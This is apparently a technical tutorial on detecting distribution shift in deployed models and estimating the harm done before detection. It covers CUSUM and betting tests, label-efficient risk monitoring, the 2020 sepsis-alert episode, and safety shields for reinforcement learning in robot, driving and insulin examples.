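### Where alarms fail in practice

**Gradual drift.** In CUSUM with a target shift of one standard deviation, small errors count as evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose the floor gets steadily more slippery and the average error rises by a thousandth of a standard deviation per stop. Without random scatter, W would stay at zero for the first 500 stops and reach 9.21 after about 636, when the shift has grown to nearly two thirds of a standard deviation.

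A sliding reference window can be much worse. If the robot compares its last 100 stops with the 100 before them, the difference under this drift stays at a tenth of a standard deviation. That is less than the random error of the comparison, so the detector may raise no alarm before the robot's clearance is gone. A fixed reference avoids this because the difference from it keeps growing. Liu and colleagues also simulated gradual drifts, and their detector again had shorter delays than previous detectors when the shift came late, but their theory covers only a sudden change to one new distribution. For a known hazard, a fixed limit on the average error is a useful backup.

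Successive errors are rarely independent. A heavy load or a dusty lens affects many stops in a row, so CUSUM counts much the same evidence repeatedly. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically, the average run length before a false alarm at h = 9.21 falls from about 64,000 stops to a few hundred, by a rough calculation.

The standard correction replaces f₀(x) and f₁(x) with the probability of x given all earlier readings, so that only the part of each reading that earlier ones don't predict counts. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts T. L. Lai's 1998 proof that CUSUM in this form is still optimal to first order under suitable conditions. Dynamics models similarly condition on the current state and action, though a load that the state doesn't include will still make the models' errors cluster.

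Conformal tests have no such correction built in. They assume that the order of normal readings doesn't matter. That assumption fails for a robot that carries heavy boxes every morning and light ones every afternoon, even though the regime hasn't changed. The theory behind WATCH originally lacked a condition on order. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and added the requirement that each new reading may depend on which values came before but not on their order.

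Ding and colleagues propose calibrating on whole nights, which is a practical way to avoid the problem. A night with its usual morning and afternoon pattern counts as a single unit, so the readings within it may depend on one another in any way, but the nights must still be comparable.

**Many detectors at once.** If a robot monitors 20 independent signals, each with a detector whose average run length is 10,000 stops, it will raise a false alarm about every 500 stops, or once every 83 minutes. To bring the combined figure back to 10,000, each detector needs an average run length of 200,000. This lengthens the detection delay by only about a third, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length. By Lorden's formula, the delay rises from 18 stops to 24 for a shift of one standard deviation, and from 295 to 391 for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

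Kuang and Xia run several betting tests in parallel, each designed to detect a different kind of change, and raise the alarm when the tests' average wealth reaches 1/α. An average of fair games is also a fair game, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below α even if the signals are closely related. If only one of 20 tests detects a change, its wealth must reach 20/α, which requires about 3 more units of evidence. The builder has to choose the tests and their weights before looking at the data. If someone adds a test after noticing a suspicious pattern and runs it on the same readings, the guarantee no longer holds.

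## Deciding whether a detected shift does harm

An alarm shows that conditions have changed but not whether anyone needs to act. Suppose the warehouse robot also uses its camera to classify objects as shelves, boxes or people. If the warehouse gets brighter lamps, every image changes, but the classifier may work as well as before. If the night crew switches to gray overalls, only a few pixels change, but the robot may start to mistake people for shelves.

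Experiments have found both detectable shifts that do little harm and harmful shifts that detectors usually miss. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, introduced faults into the data of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which customers will cancel. In one week a fault erased the profile data of a substantial share of customers, yet repairing it would hardly have improved the predictions. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, used a set of new photographs that differ only subtly from a standard image dataset but on which classifiers do worse. They tested five methods that look for changed distributions, each set to a false-alarm rate of 10%. Given batches of 50 new photographs, these methods raised an alarm between 4% and 12% of the time, about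 as often as they would if nothing had changed.

The direct way to measure harm is to compare the model's outputs with the right answers (labels). But labels often arrive late. The streaming service waits 37 days to learn whether a prediction was right, so even a test that needed only one label would have a detection delay of 37 days. A lender may wait months for a loan to default. Some labels never arrive, and some change because of the prediction. If a nurse responds to a correct warning and the patient stays well, the warning can look false.

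### Comparing errors with a stated limit

When labels arrive promptly, a builder can monitor errors directly. Each decision gets a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the expected loss is the risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which was slower than WATCH in the previous section, calculates an upper bound on the risk before deployment and a lower bound on the average risk since deployment. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. A harmless shift doesn't change the risk, so it shouldn't set off the alarm.

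An average over the whole deployment reacts slowly to late changes. Suppose the classifier starts with an error rate of 5%, the builder tolerates 10%, and the rate jumps to 25% after 1,000 decisions. The average passes 10% only after another 333 decisions. If the jump comes after 10,000 decisions, it takes another 3,333, even if the builder knows the error rate exactly.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the risk at each step instead. Their method uses the betting approach described earlier, but it bets on the size of the loss:

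Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)), with M₀ = 1 and an alarm when Mₜ ≥ 1/δ

Here zₜ is the loss, ε is the highest acceptable risk, and λₜ is the size of the bet, which must be set before zₜ is known. If the risk never exceeds ε, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most δ. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of 10%, the average factor is 1. At an error rate of 30%, the wealth grows from 1 to 10, the alarm level for δ = 0.1, in roughly 15 decisions.

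The method sets the bet, λ, from the average of past losses. It bets nothing while the average is below the limit, and more as the average rises above it. This avoids most of what a fixed bet would lose in a long quiet period, but an average over a long history is slow to rise. Timans and colleagues therefore also tried using only the most recent losses.

In one test by Timans and colleagues, a classifier trained on everyday photographs had to flag pictures of house numbers as outliers, while the share of house numbers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. Both ε and δ were 0.1. Using the last 50 steps, the betting test raised its alarm an average of 349 steps after the risk passed the limit. Comparing the recent error rate directly with the risk limit took 77 steps, but broke the false-alarm limit at 71% of the outlier thresholds tested. The betting test raised no false alarms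 at any threshold. Its delay fell to 176 steps when it received ten labels per step instead of one. Timans and colleagues got similar results with satellite images taken over several years and with data from a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out.

The method assumes nothing about the kind of shift, but it needs a label after every decision. It suits the robot's braking, because the robot can measure its clearance after each stop, but it would suit the classifier only if somebody checked every image.

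Timans and colleagues also run one test for each possible decision threshold, which gives the builder a shrinking list of thresholds that still appear acceptable. If the list becomes empty, changing the threshold won't be enough to fix the model. The false-alarm guarantee holds for each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a builder who keeps switching to whichever one looks best.

### Correcting model-made labels with a few true ones

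If people can label only a few cases, another model can label the rest, and the few true labels can correct its mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build this correction into the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. At each step, they estimate the risk as

η · (loss on unlabeled cases, using model-made labels) + (true loss on labeled cases) − η · (loss on those same labeled cases, using model-made labels)

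Each loss is an average, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the model-made labels.

Suppose a larger model, too slow to run on the robot, labels 1,000 of its images overnight, and a person labels another 50 chosen at random. With η = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. According to the larger model's labels, the robot misclassified 80 of the 1,000 images, or 8%.
2. According to the person, it misclassified 9 of the other 50, or 18%.
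3. According to the larger model's labels for those same 50, it misclassified 5, or 10%.
4. The larger model therefore understates the error rate by about 18 − 10 = 8 percentage points.
5. The corrected estimate is 8 + 8 = 16%.

The person's labels alone give 18%, with a standard error of 5.4 points. If the larger model's five errors are all among the person's nine, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.9 points. The correction removes the bias on average even if the larger model labels badly, but bad labels can add noise. The method therefore sets η from earlier data and lowers it when the larger model's labels predict the true losses poorly. At η = 0, the estimate uses only the person's labels.

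The correction works only if the labeled and unlabeled cases come from the same distribution. If the person checks only images that look suspicious, the estimate will be wrong. The method also needs at least one true label at every step, but it makes no assumption about the type of shift or the quality of the labeling model. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues set that limit at 25%, which would be high for an alarm that stops a warehouse.

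The monitor received one true label and 15 unlabeled cases per step. In the first test, noise in a stream of photographs gradually increased, and the average risk passed its limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with the correction and at about step 800 with true labels alone. A monitor without any true labels never raised an alarm. In the second test, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and the average risk passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the correction and at about step 530 with true labels alone.

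The correction shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. This modest gain is worthwhile where model-made labels are cheap, but better labels help more. In the question-answering test, the alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labeling model, compared with step 509 with a small open model.

### Measuring disagreement when there are no labels

D3M, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, needs no labels after deployment. It uses disagreement among models that fit the same training data, one of the signals compared earlier. Under the brighter lamps, these models may all still classify a worker as a person. If they disagree about a worker in gray overalls, the deployed model may be wrong. The method has three stages:

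1. **Train.** The last layer of the network learns a probability distribution over its outputs instead of a single output for each input. Sampling from this distribution gives alternative sets of predictions, and the average gives the deployed model's own prediction.
2. **Calibrate.** D3M takes a batch of held-out inputs from the old conditions and samples many alternative sets of predictions. It calculates how often each set disagrees with the deployed model and records the highest rate. Repeating this on many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
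3. **Deploy.** D3M does the same with a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 10% per batch.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. In the table, Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the original training data and retrains models during deployment. MMD-D compares the distributions of old and new inputs.

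| Shift | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 20 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | MMD-D, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% | 27% |
| New photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% | 5% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% | 69% |

The percentages are the share of harmful shifts detected. D3M came close to Detectron on the tissue slides but was less reliable on the heart-disease records, where its detection rate varied widely between training runs. If the robot checked one batch after another, a detection rate of 74% per batch on the new photographs would mean an average delay of roughly 70 inputs, and a 10% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every 500 inputs. D3M's false-alarm rate therefore isn't comparable to the lifelong limits of the two previous methods.

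Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on models that use hospital records to predict which patients will die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost almost no accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added patients outside that range, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. This is good evidence that D3M can avoid raising alarms over harmless drift in a realistic setting.

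The theory behind D3M is weaker than these results. It assumes that the right answer to each input stays the same. Even under that assumption, disagreement doesn't prove harm, because the deployed model may be right and the alternatives wrong. Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that disagreement implies harm if it rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error on old data and κ limits how much the probability of any event can change between the old and new inputs. But disagreement is such an event, so it can rise by at most κ, and the condition can never hold. An alarm from D3M is therefore a reason to check some labels, but it doesn't measure lost accuracy.

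D3M can also miss real harm. If the deployed model was already poor before the shift, other models that perform equally well may disagree with it as much on old inputs as on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues show that, in that case, the detection rate stays near the false-alarm rate no matter how many new inputs arrive.

### Separating a changed population from a broken pipeline

Suppose the streaming service's records suddenly show much less listening. Customers may have lost interest, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match customers with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, so customers are as likely to stay as before. The model receives the same numbers in both cases, but the effect on its accuracy differs, and so does the right repair.

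Methods that estimate accuracy without new labels usually assume one of these causes. Importance weighting, the kind of reweighting that WATCH uses, assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that only the recorded features changed, so it matches current records to old ones and keeps the old labels. Leest and colleagues compared each estimate with the model's true F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cancellations against false warnings. When customers' behavior changed, the average error was 0.01 for importance weighting and 0.41 for optimal transport. When the records failed to match, the errors were 0.16 and 0.05, respectively. With both changes at once, they were 0.11 and 0.36, both larger than the error of 0.06 from assuming that nothing had changed.

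Their own method, counterfactual model testing, reproduces both kinds of change on old data with known labels:

1. **Find pipeline changes.** The builder logs how the software produces each feature, for example whether a match succeeded or how old a stored table was, and compares these logs with those from the old data.
2. **Copy the faults.** If the customer's age is now missing in 60% of records, the method deletes it from 60% of the old records and fills the gaps as the live software does.
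3. **Copy the population change.** It reweights the old records to match the current ones, using only features that the faults haven't affected.
4. **Estimate the harm.** It runs the model on the altered records and compares the predictions with the known labels.
5. **Estimate the value of a repair.** It undoes one fault, repeats the test and records the difference.

Leest and colleagues tested this on twelve public tabular datasets and on data about cancellations, trip times and loan defaults, simulating faults in all of them. For cancellations with missing data, the method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming no change. The method was the most accurate in most comparisons. The researchers gave it a list of the faults present, and its errors were larger when the list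 included only some of four simultaneous faults.

In the twelve-week example at the streaming service, the method could estimate accuracy every week without waiting 37 days for labels. It identified the most valuable repair in week 9 and showed in week 12 that refreshing an outdated table would slightly lower the F1 score. But it missed a sharp fall in accuracy in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The fall also occurred without the simulated faults, so the customers had probably changed in a way the reweighting didn't capture. The method assumes that customers who look alike in the unaffected features still behave as they did before.

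The method gives an estimate rather than an alarm, so it has no overall false-alarm guarantee. In the streaming example, it checked five parts of the pipeline every week, each at a significance level of 0.1. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a normal week could be as high as 41%. A false flag should do little harm if the builder looks at the estimated benefit before repairing anything.

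### The sepsis alerts of 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital system had to make this kind of decision with hardly any of these tools. It ran the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital system paused them three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

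Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, with at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the week three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
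| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the share came from canceled elective surgery, which left a smaller and sicker group of patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, the same 953 alerts a day would have been only 14% of those remaining. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the patients who were there. The share had already reached 15% two weeks after the first case, so someone watching it could have noticed the shift before the hospital system paused the alerts.

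Noticing the shift wouldn't have shown whether the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and they point out that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. They add that hospitals designed their responses to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so those responses may not suit patients with COVID-19. Pausing the alerts removed a burden, but these counts don't show how many useful warnings the hospital lost.

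*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives clinicians a checklist of possible changes, such as new equipment that supplies data to a model, along with ways to recognize each one and limit its effects. It also calls for hospital teams to set up procedures for monitoring and updating their models. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, a sepsis model that marks unfamiliar patients and faulty data as indeterminate instead of making a prediction.

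Staff still have to sort through many false alerts. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) cites an independent study in which the Epic model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alerts for each true one. Some of the trouble in 2020 may therefore have been unrelated to the pandemic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) covered nearly 32,000 hospital stays and found a sensitivity of 62%, with six false alerts for each true one. The two results come from different settings, so comparing them doesn't give a precise measure of progress.

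A hospital in the same position today could have clinicians review a random sample of patients each week, including some without alerts, and use the results to correct model-made labels. This would show whether the error rate had risen, and the number of alerts would show the burden on staff.

### What unlabeled data cannot reveal

The pandemic may also have changed what some symptoms meant. A fever that once pointed to a bacterial infection could now be a sign of COVID-19. If only the meaning changes, no method can detect the shift without labels, because the inputs are the same as they would be without it. This is also true of a dormant change, but here a probe helps only if it returns the correct label. For example, driving slowly past the yellow tape won't reveal that it now marks a no-go area.

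Even when a shift is visible, a label-free method can't determine whether it does harm without a further assumption. Suppose two warehouses start using brighter yellow tape, which still marks loading bays in one but marks no-go areas in the other. The images are identical, so the method must give the same verdict in both warehouses, and it will be wrong in one. The further assumption might be that the right answers haven't changed, as in D3M, or that similar customers still behave alike, as in counterfactual testing.

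The robot's builder therefore needs some true labels, and has to choose where to collect them. Suppose a rule change makes 20% of the robot's decisions about tape wrong, and tape comes up in 1% of all decisions. If someone checks decisions at random, they need about 1,500 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors. If they check only decisions about tape, 14 are enough. But checking only those decisions requires someone to suspect in advance that the meaning of the tape might change, so the builder should also keep a smaller random check of all decisions.

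## Measuring the harm done before the agent notices

An alarm goes off some time after the change it detects, and the robot can do harm in the meantime. A short calculation gives a rough figure. Let p₀ be the probability of a violation at each stop before the change, and p₁ the probability after it. Then

excess harm ≈ (p₁ − p₀) · (detection delay + response delay) + extra violations during recovery

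Suppose obstacles sometimes appear close in front of the warehouse robot, and it breaks its half-meter condition at 0.1% of stops on a dry floor and 2% on wax. With an average run length of 10,000 stops, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of 18.4 stops for the good sensor and 295 for the cruder one. During this delay, the robot commits about 0.35 extra violations with the good sensor and 5.6 with the cruder one, although the floor is equally slippery in both cases.

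Until the robot changes its behavior, a stop after the alarm is as dangerous as one before it. If a supervisor takes ten minutes to confirm the alarm, the robot makes 60 more stops, which add 1.1 violations. If the violation rate then falls steadily to its old level over 200 stops, recovery adds another 1.9. With the good sensor, the total is about 3.4, and only a tenth of it comes before the alarm, so letting the robot slow down before the supervisor answers would help much more than a faster detector. With the cruder sensor, the total is about 8.6, and two thirds of it comes before the alarm, so the builder should improve the sensor first.

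Detectors measure delay in readings, but the harm done during that delay depends on how often the system acts. Xie and colleagues point out that a delay of 60 readings lasts two months if readings come daily and one second if they come 60 times a second. If the robot logs only every tenth stop, a delay of 18.4 readings spans 184 stops, and violations with the good sensor rise from 0.35 to 3.5.

### Putting a price on false alarms

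Factories have long used this kind of calculation to tune their alarms. *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts*, from 1975, shows how to choose the number of items to sample, how often to sample, and where to put the control limit to minimize the combined cost of sampling, investigating alarms and making defective products.

For the robot, the builder needs to price a false alarm in violations. Suppose conditions change once every N stops, a false alarm does as much damage as c violations, and each stop after a change supplies D units of evidence. With an average run length of γ, the expected harm per stop before alarms and from false alarms is about

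(p₁ − p₀) · ln γ / (N · D) + c/γ

This is smallest when γ = c · N · D / (p₁ − p₀). If the floor changes once a month and a false alarm is a hundredth as bad as a violation, the best γ is about 68,000 stops for the good sensor, or one false alarm every eight days. For the cruder sensor it is about 4,300 stops, or one every twelve hours. The cruder sensor needs the more sensitive alarm in this example because it takes much longer to reach extra certainty, even though a builder annoyed by its noise may want to make the alarm less sensitive.

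Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, prove a bound with the same parts as the excess-harm sum. Their controller tries to hold a machine's output steady while the machine's response changes at unknown times. A perfect controller would leave only random noise in the output. Excess harm is therefore the sum of the squared output errors that such a controller would have canceled. With C changes, it is at most

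C · (cost per step × longest detection delay) + (C + 1) · (cost per step × exploration steps) + (C + 1) · R

The exploration steps come at the start and after each alarm, when the controller tries random inputs to learn how the machine responds. R covers the errors that remain while the controller refines its estimates. In this setting, a change that matters raises the power of the output above the noise level, so the harm triggers the alarm and the controller doesn't need to probe for dormant changes.

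The delay and the exploration period grow only with the logarithm of the length of the run. But the proof assumes that each regime lasts long enough for detection and relearning, and that every change raises the output power by at least a known minimum. The constants are also very large. Suppose neither the noise nor the output ever exceeds three standard deviations of the noise, and a change doubles the output power. For a run of a million steps and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires a detection window of about 1.4 million readings, which is more than the run contains. The bound is useful for seeing where harm comes from and how it scales, but not for predicting how much harm will occur.

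Madhusudanarao and Singh also show that detection doesn't help a controller that can't respond strongly enough. If the required input stays beyond the controller's limits, harm continues at a steady rate even when the controller has a perfect model of the machine. A robot whose brakes are too weak to stop it on wax has the same problem, unless it slows down.

### Why faint shifts can do more harm

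For a shift of δ standard deviations, detection delay is proportional to 1/δ². If the harm per stop is proportional to δ, the harm before the alarm is proportional to 1/δ, so smaller shifts do more total harm. The table is for the good sensor and treats the full wax, which adds 0.019 violations per stop, as a shift of one standard deviation.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Detection delay | Extra violations if harm per stop is proportional to δ | Extra violations if it is proportional to δ² |
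|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 stops | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1/2 | 74 stops | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 1/4 | 295 stops | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 1/10 | 1,842 stops | 3.5 | 0.35 |

The harm can't keep growing as shifts get fainter, because a regime eventually ends. If a floor stays slippery for one day, or 8,640 stops, the most harmful shift is the one that takes exactly that long to detect. That shift is about a twentieth of a standard deviation and causes 7.6 extra violations. Fainter shifts cause less harm, even though the robot never detects them.

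Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2020), in *Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits*, study learners that repeatedly choose among options with uncertain rewards. Many earlier methods assumed that every change exceeded some minimum size. They object that a learner that neglects a slightly better option for a long time can lose a great deal of reward in total. A change that leaves the best option the same causes no such loss, however long it goes unnoticed. Their method allows faint changes if the periods before and after them are long enough, with the required length growing as 1/δ², where δ is the size of the change.

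### Where the calculation goes wrong

A shift often does harm only past some threshold. On dry concrete the robot has clearance to spare, so a slight loss of friction does no harm even if it lasts for years. Shifts just past the threshold are the most worrying because they already do harm but take longer to detect than larger ones.

An expected count is also a poor guide when a single violation can do irreversible harm, such as crushing someone's foot. The builder then needs to know the chance of at least one violation. At 2% per stop, that chance is about 31% over the good sensor's delay and 99.7% over the cruder one's.

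Sometimes the harm compounds, as when a leaking robot spreads oil along its route. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* describes a penalty for such cases, due to H. V. Poor, which grows exponentially with the delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) recommends weighting long delays more heavily when undetected changes could be enormously costly. A standard form for a delay of d steps is

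penalty = (βᵈ − 1) / (β − 1)

As β approaches 1, the penalty approaches d, as in the simple calculation. With β = 1.01, the penalty is about 20 units for a delay of 18.4 stops and about 1,780 for a delay of 295. The penalty for the longer delay is then 89 times as large, compared with 16 times in the simple calculation.

The same formula, with β below 1, covers the case where someone else may notice the shift first. If a forklift driver has a 1% chance at each stop of spotting the wax and immediately making the robot safe, β is 0.99. The cruder sensor's expected delay then falls from 295 stops to 95, and its extra violations from 5.6 to 1.8. This reduction is less certain for faint shifts, which people may also miss.

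### What goes wrong before the alarm

On matte wax, the robot gives its usual braking command with its usual confidence. The calculation works well for confident wrong actions like this one, because they stop once the robot detects the change and responds. Other failures are harder to fix by detecting the change sooner.

One problem is an outdated safety limit, such as a clearance that is now too small. A limit on total harm doesn't solve this. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) explains that such a limit doesn't prevent any particular unsafe action. If the robot may violate its condition at 0.2% of stops, it is allowed about 518 violations a month, and the 5.6 extra violations before a late alarm use only about 1% of that allowance.

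Tomashevskiy proposes a shield that converts the remaining budget into a limit on each action and adjusts its margins using signals such as traffic density. The signals matter because a limit based only on the unused budget could be loosest after a long quiet period, just before the floor changes.

Irreversible actions may continue to cause harm after the alarm. Insulin, for example, keeps acting after the injection and cannot be taken back. If a controller gives too much before it detects that a patient has become more sensitive, the dangerous fall in blood sugar may come after the alarm. Counting violations only up to the alarm would exclude it. Where effects are delayed, each violation needs to count against the action that caused it.

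The learner can also store mislabeled experience. Until the alarm, a robot that updates its dry-floor model will add stops on waxed floors to that model's data, which can spoil the braking rule for the next dry floor. The controller by Madhusudanarao and Singh keeps learning during the delay, but clears its estimates and stored readings at the alarm. It then fits a new model using only data recorded entirely after the restart. This removes the mislabeled data but also discards good data, so a false alarm forces the controller to relearn what it had already learned. To keep its dry-floor model, a robot has to estimate when the change happened and remove everything recorded since.

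### Tightening limits when conditions change too fast

In Tomashevskiy (2026), *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, the agent becomes more careful when it expects conditions to change faster than it can safely adapt. The method works as follows:

1. **Forecast.** A network summarizes recent driving conditions as a point in a learned space. Another network predicts where that point will be ten updates later.
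2. **Compare demand with capacity.** Demand is the distance between the two points. Capacity is a high quantile of the distances after which the agent's violation rate stayed acceptably low over a recovery period in training. The ratio ρ is demand divided by capacity.
3. **Tighten.** If ρ exceeds 1, the highest permitted risk falls from τ₀ to τ₀ − λ(ρ − 1), where λ sets how strongly the method reacts.
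4. **Shield.** If the agent proposes an action above the limit, the shield substitutes the permitted action with the lowest predicted risk. If no action is permitted, it uses a conservative fallback.

With τ₀ = 0.3, λ = 0.2 and ρ = 1.5, for example, the limit falls to 0.2, and the shield blocks an action with a predicted risk of 0.25 that it would normally allow. The method can also use ρ in training, by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the agent takes a risky action while demand exceeds capacity.

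Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a highway. The traffic's density, speed and aggressiveness changed during the run, as did the noise in the car's observations. Each version trained for 20,000 steps with each of ten random seeds.

| Version | Violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000-step average | Violation rate 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch |
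|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.070 |
| Training penalty only | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.060 |
| Shield only | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| Both | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.040 |

The combined version lowered early violations by 36%. Its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of the shield alone, which had the lowest rates on the other two measures, but not with the baseline's. This is good evidence that the method reduced violations, but it doesn't show whether adding the training penalty works better than using the shield alone.

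It also gives little evidence about recovery from a change. The traffic switched with probability 0.5 at every step, so a regime lasted two steps on average, and each "early" window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 further switches. The baseline's early and late rates are nearly equal, as one would expect if both measure its average behavior in constantly changing traffic. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that these windows don't isolate recovery from a single switch. Further tests used switching probabilities as low as 0.01, but a 1,000-step window would still contain about ten switches.

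Fast switching also makes the forecasts hard to interpret. If the agent updates its estimate at every step, a regime has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting through the forecast's ten updates. The improvement may therefore come mainly from stricter limits in general rather than from anticipating particular changes. Tomashevskiy doesn't fully analyze driving performance, so some of the improvement could also come from the car merging less often or more slowly.

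The agent was also still learning to drive. Its memory could hold a million steps, fifty times the length of the run, so it never discarded experience from earlier traffic. The violations therefore include a mix of ordinary beginner's errors, errors from outdated experience and failures to recover.

The forecast would probably give no warning of an overnight waxing, because the robot's data contains no sign of it beforehand. The method works better for changes that build up or follow a pattern, such as traffic thickening before rush hour.

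### Safety learned on one simulated patient

Simulated diabetes treatment shows more clearly how much harm can accumulate when a system never notices a shift. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a simulator in which a learned policy recommends insulin doses and meals. They trained eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms for three types of treatment and three age groups. Each policy learned from one simulated patient and was then tested on nine others, whose insulin sensitivity and absorption rate it couldn't observe. Training episodes lasted one day, and tests lasted seven.

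The main measure was time in range, the share of time with blood sugar between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter. Kwon and colleagues set targets of at least 80% for time in range and below 5 for a risk index. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients. None did on the new patients, and their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. The eighth algorithm had failed in training too, with a time in range of 37%.

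For one standard algorithm, constrained policy optimization, time in range fell from 87.3% to 76.7%, which adds 2.5 hours a day outside the safe range, or almost 18 hours over the week. The policies had no alarm and didn't adapt, so the calculation runs until the end of the test. But the shift was present from the first step, so the experiment doesn't measure detection or recovery.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts each patient's blood sugar for up to two hours after a proposed action. It adapts to each patient by weighting several learned patterns of blood-sugar change to fit that patient's recent data. To allow for prediction errors, it penalizes actions predicted to take blood sugar below 80, rather than the clinical limit of 70. For patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump, the shield raised time in range by 2.0 to 14.2 points across the eight algorithms, including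 13.5 points for constrained policy optimization. For type 1 diabetes, the average gain was 4.5 points, and two algorithms did slightly worse.

A theorem states that if the predictor overestimates blood sugar by at most 10 with a given probability, a permitted action keeps blood sugar at or above 70 with at least that probability. The working shield is less strict. It makes flagged actions less likely without ruling them out, and it pauses its predictions when blood sugar is between 60 and 80, where it tended to overreact to noise. The theorem therefore gives no protection in that range, when a patient is about to fall below 70 or has just done so. Kwon and colleagues add that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. Right after such an event, the shield's recent data still describe the patient's earlier condition.

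A safety mechanism can add to the harm. A simpler shield that followed fixed rules often did worse than no shield. Its large corrections for high blood sugar pushed patients' blood sugar too low, which triggered a recommendation to eat and sent it up again. The simpler shield sometimes beat the predictive shield when the underlying policy was very poor, because the predictive shield chooses among that policy's suggestions.

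### Testing with hidden, isolated switches

To measure the harm from an unannounced shift, a tester should hide the switch time from the agent and avoid switching at obvious moments, such as the start of an episode. One way is to give every step the same small chance of a switch. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this in runs of 50,000 steps, with average gaps of about 76, 660 and 5,700 steps between switches. Its method restarts the learner when it detects a change, and it missed more changes when switches were frequent.

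Frequent switches are realistic in some settings, but they don't show how an agent recovers. With switches 76 steps apart on average, about 98% of regimes would end within the cruder sensor's 295-step delay. To isolate recovery, each run should have one switch at a random time, followed by enough steps for the agent to detect it, respond and relearn. A matched run without a switch gives the normal violation rate.

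These paired runs can also test the alarm. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) counts correct detections, missed changes and false alarms, and plots the distribution of delays for the detected changes. Leaving out missed changes can make a detector look faster than it is. If 60 of 100 changes set off the alarm within 18 stops and the other 40 never do, the plot shows only delays of 18 stops or fewer. Dividing the number of detections by all 100 changes is safer, because the curve then levels off at 60%.

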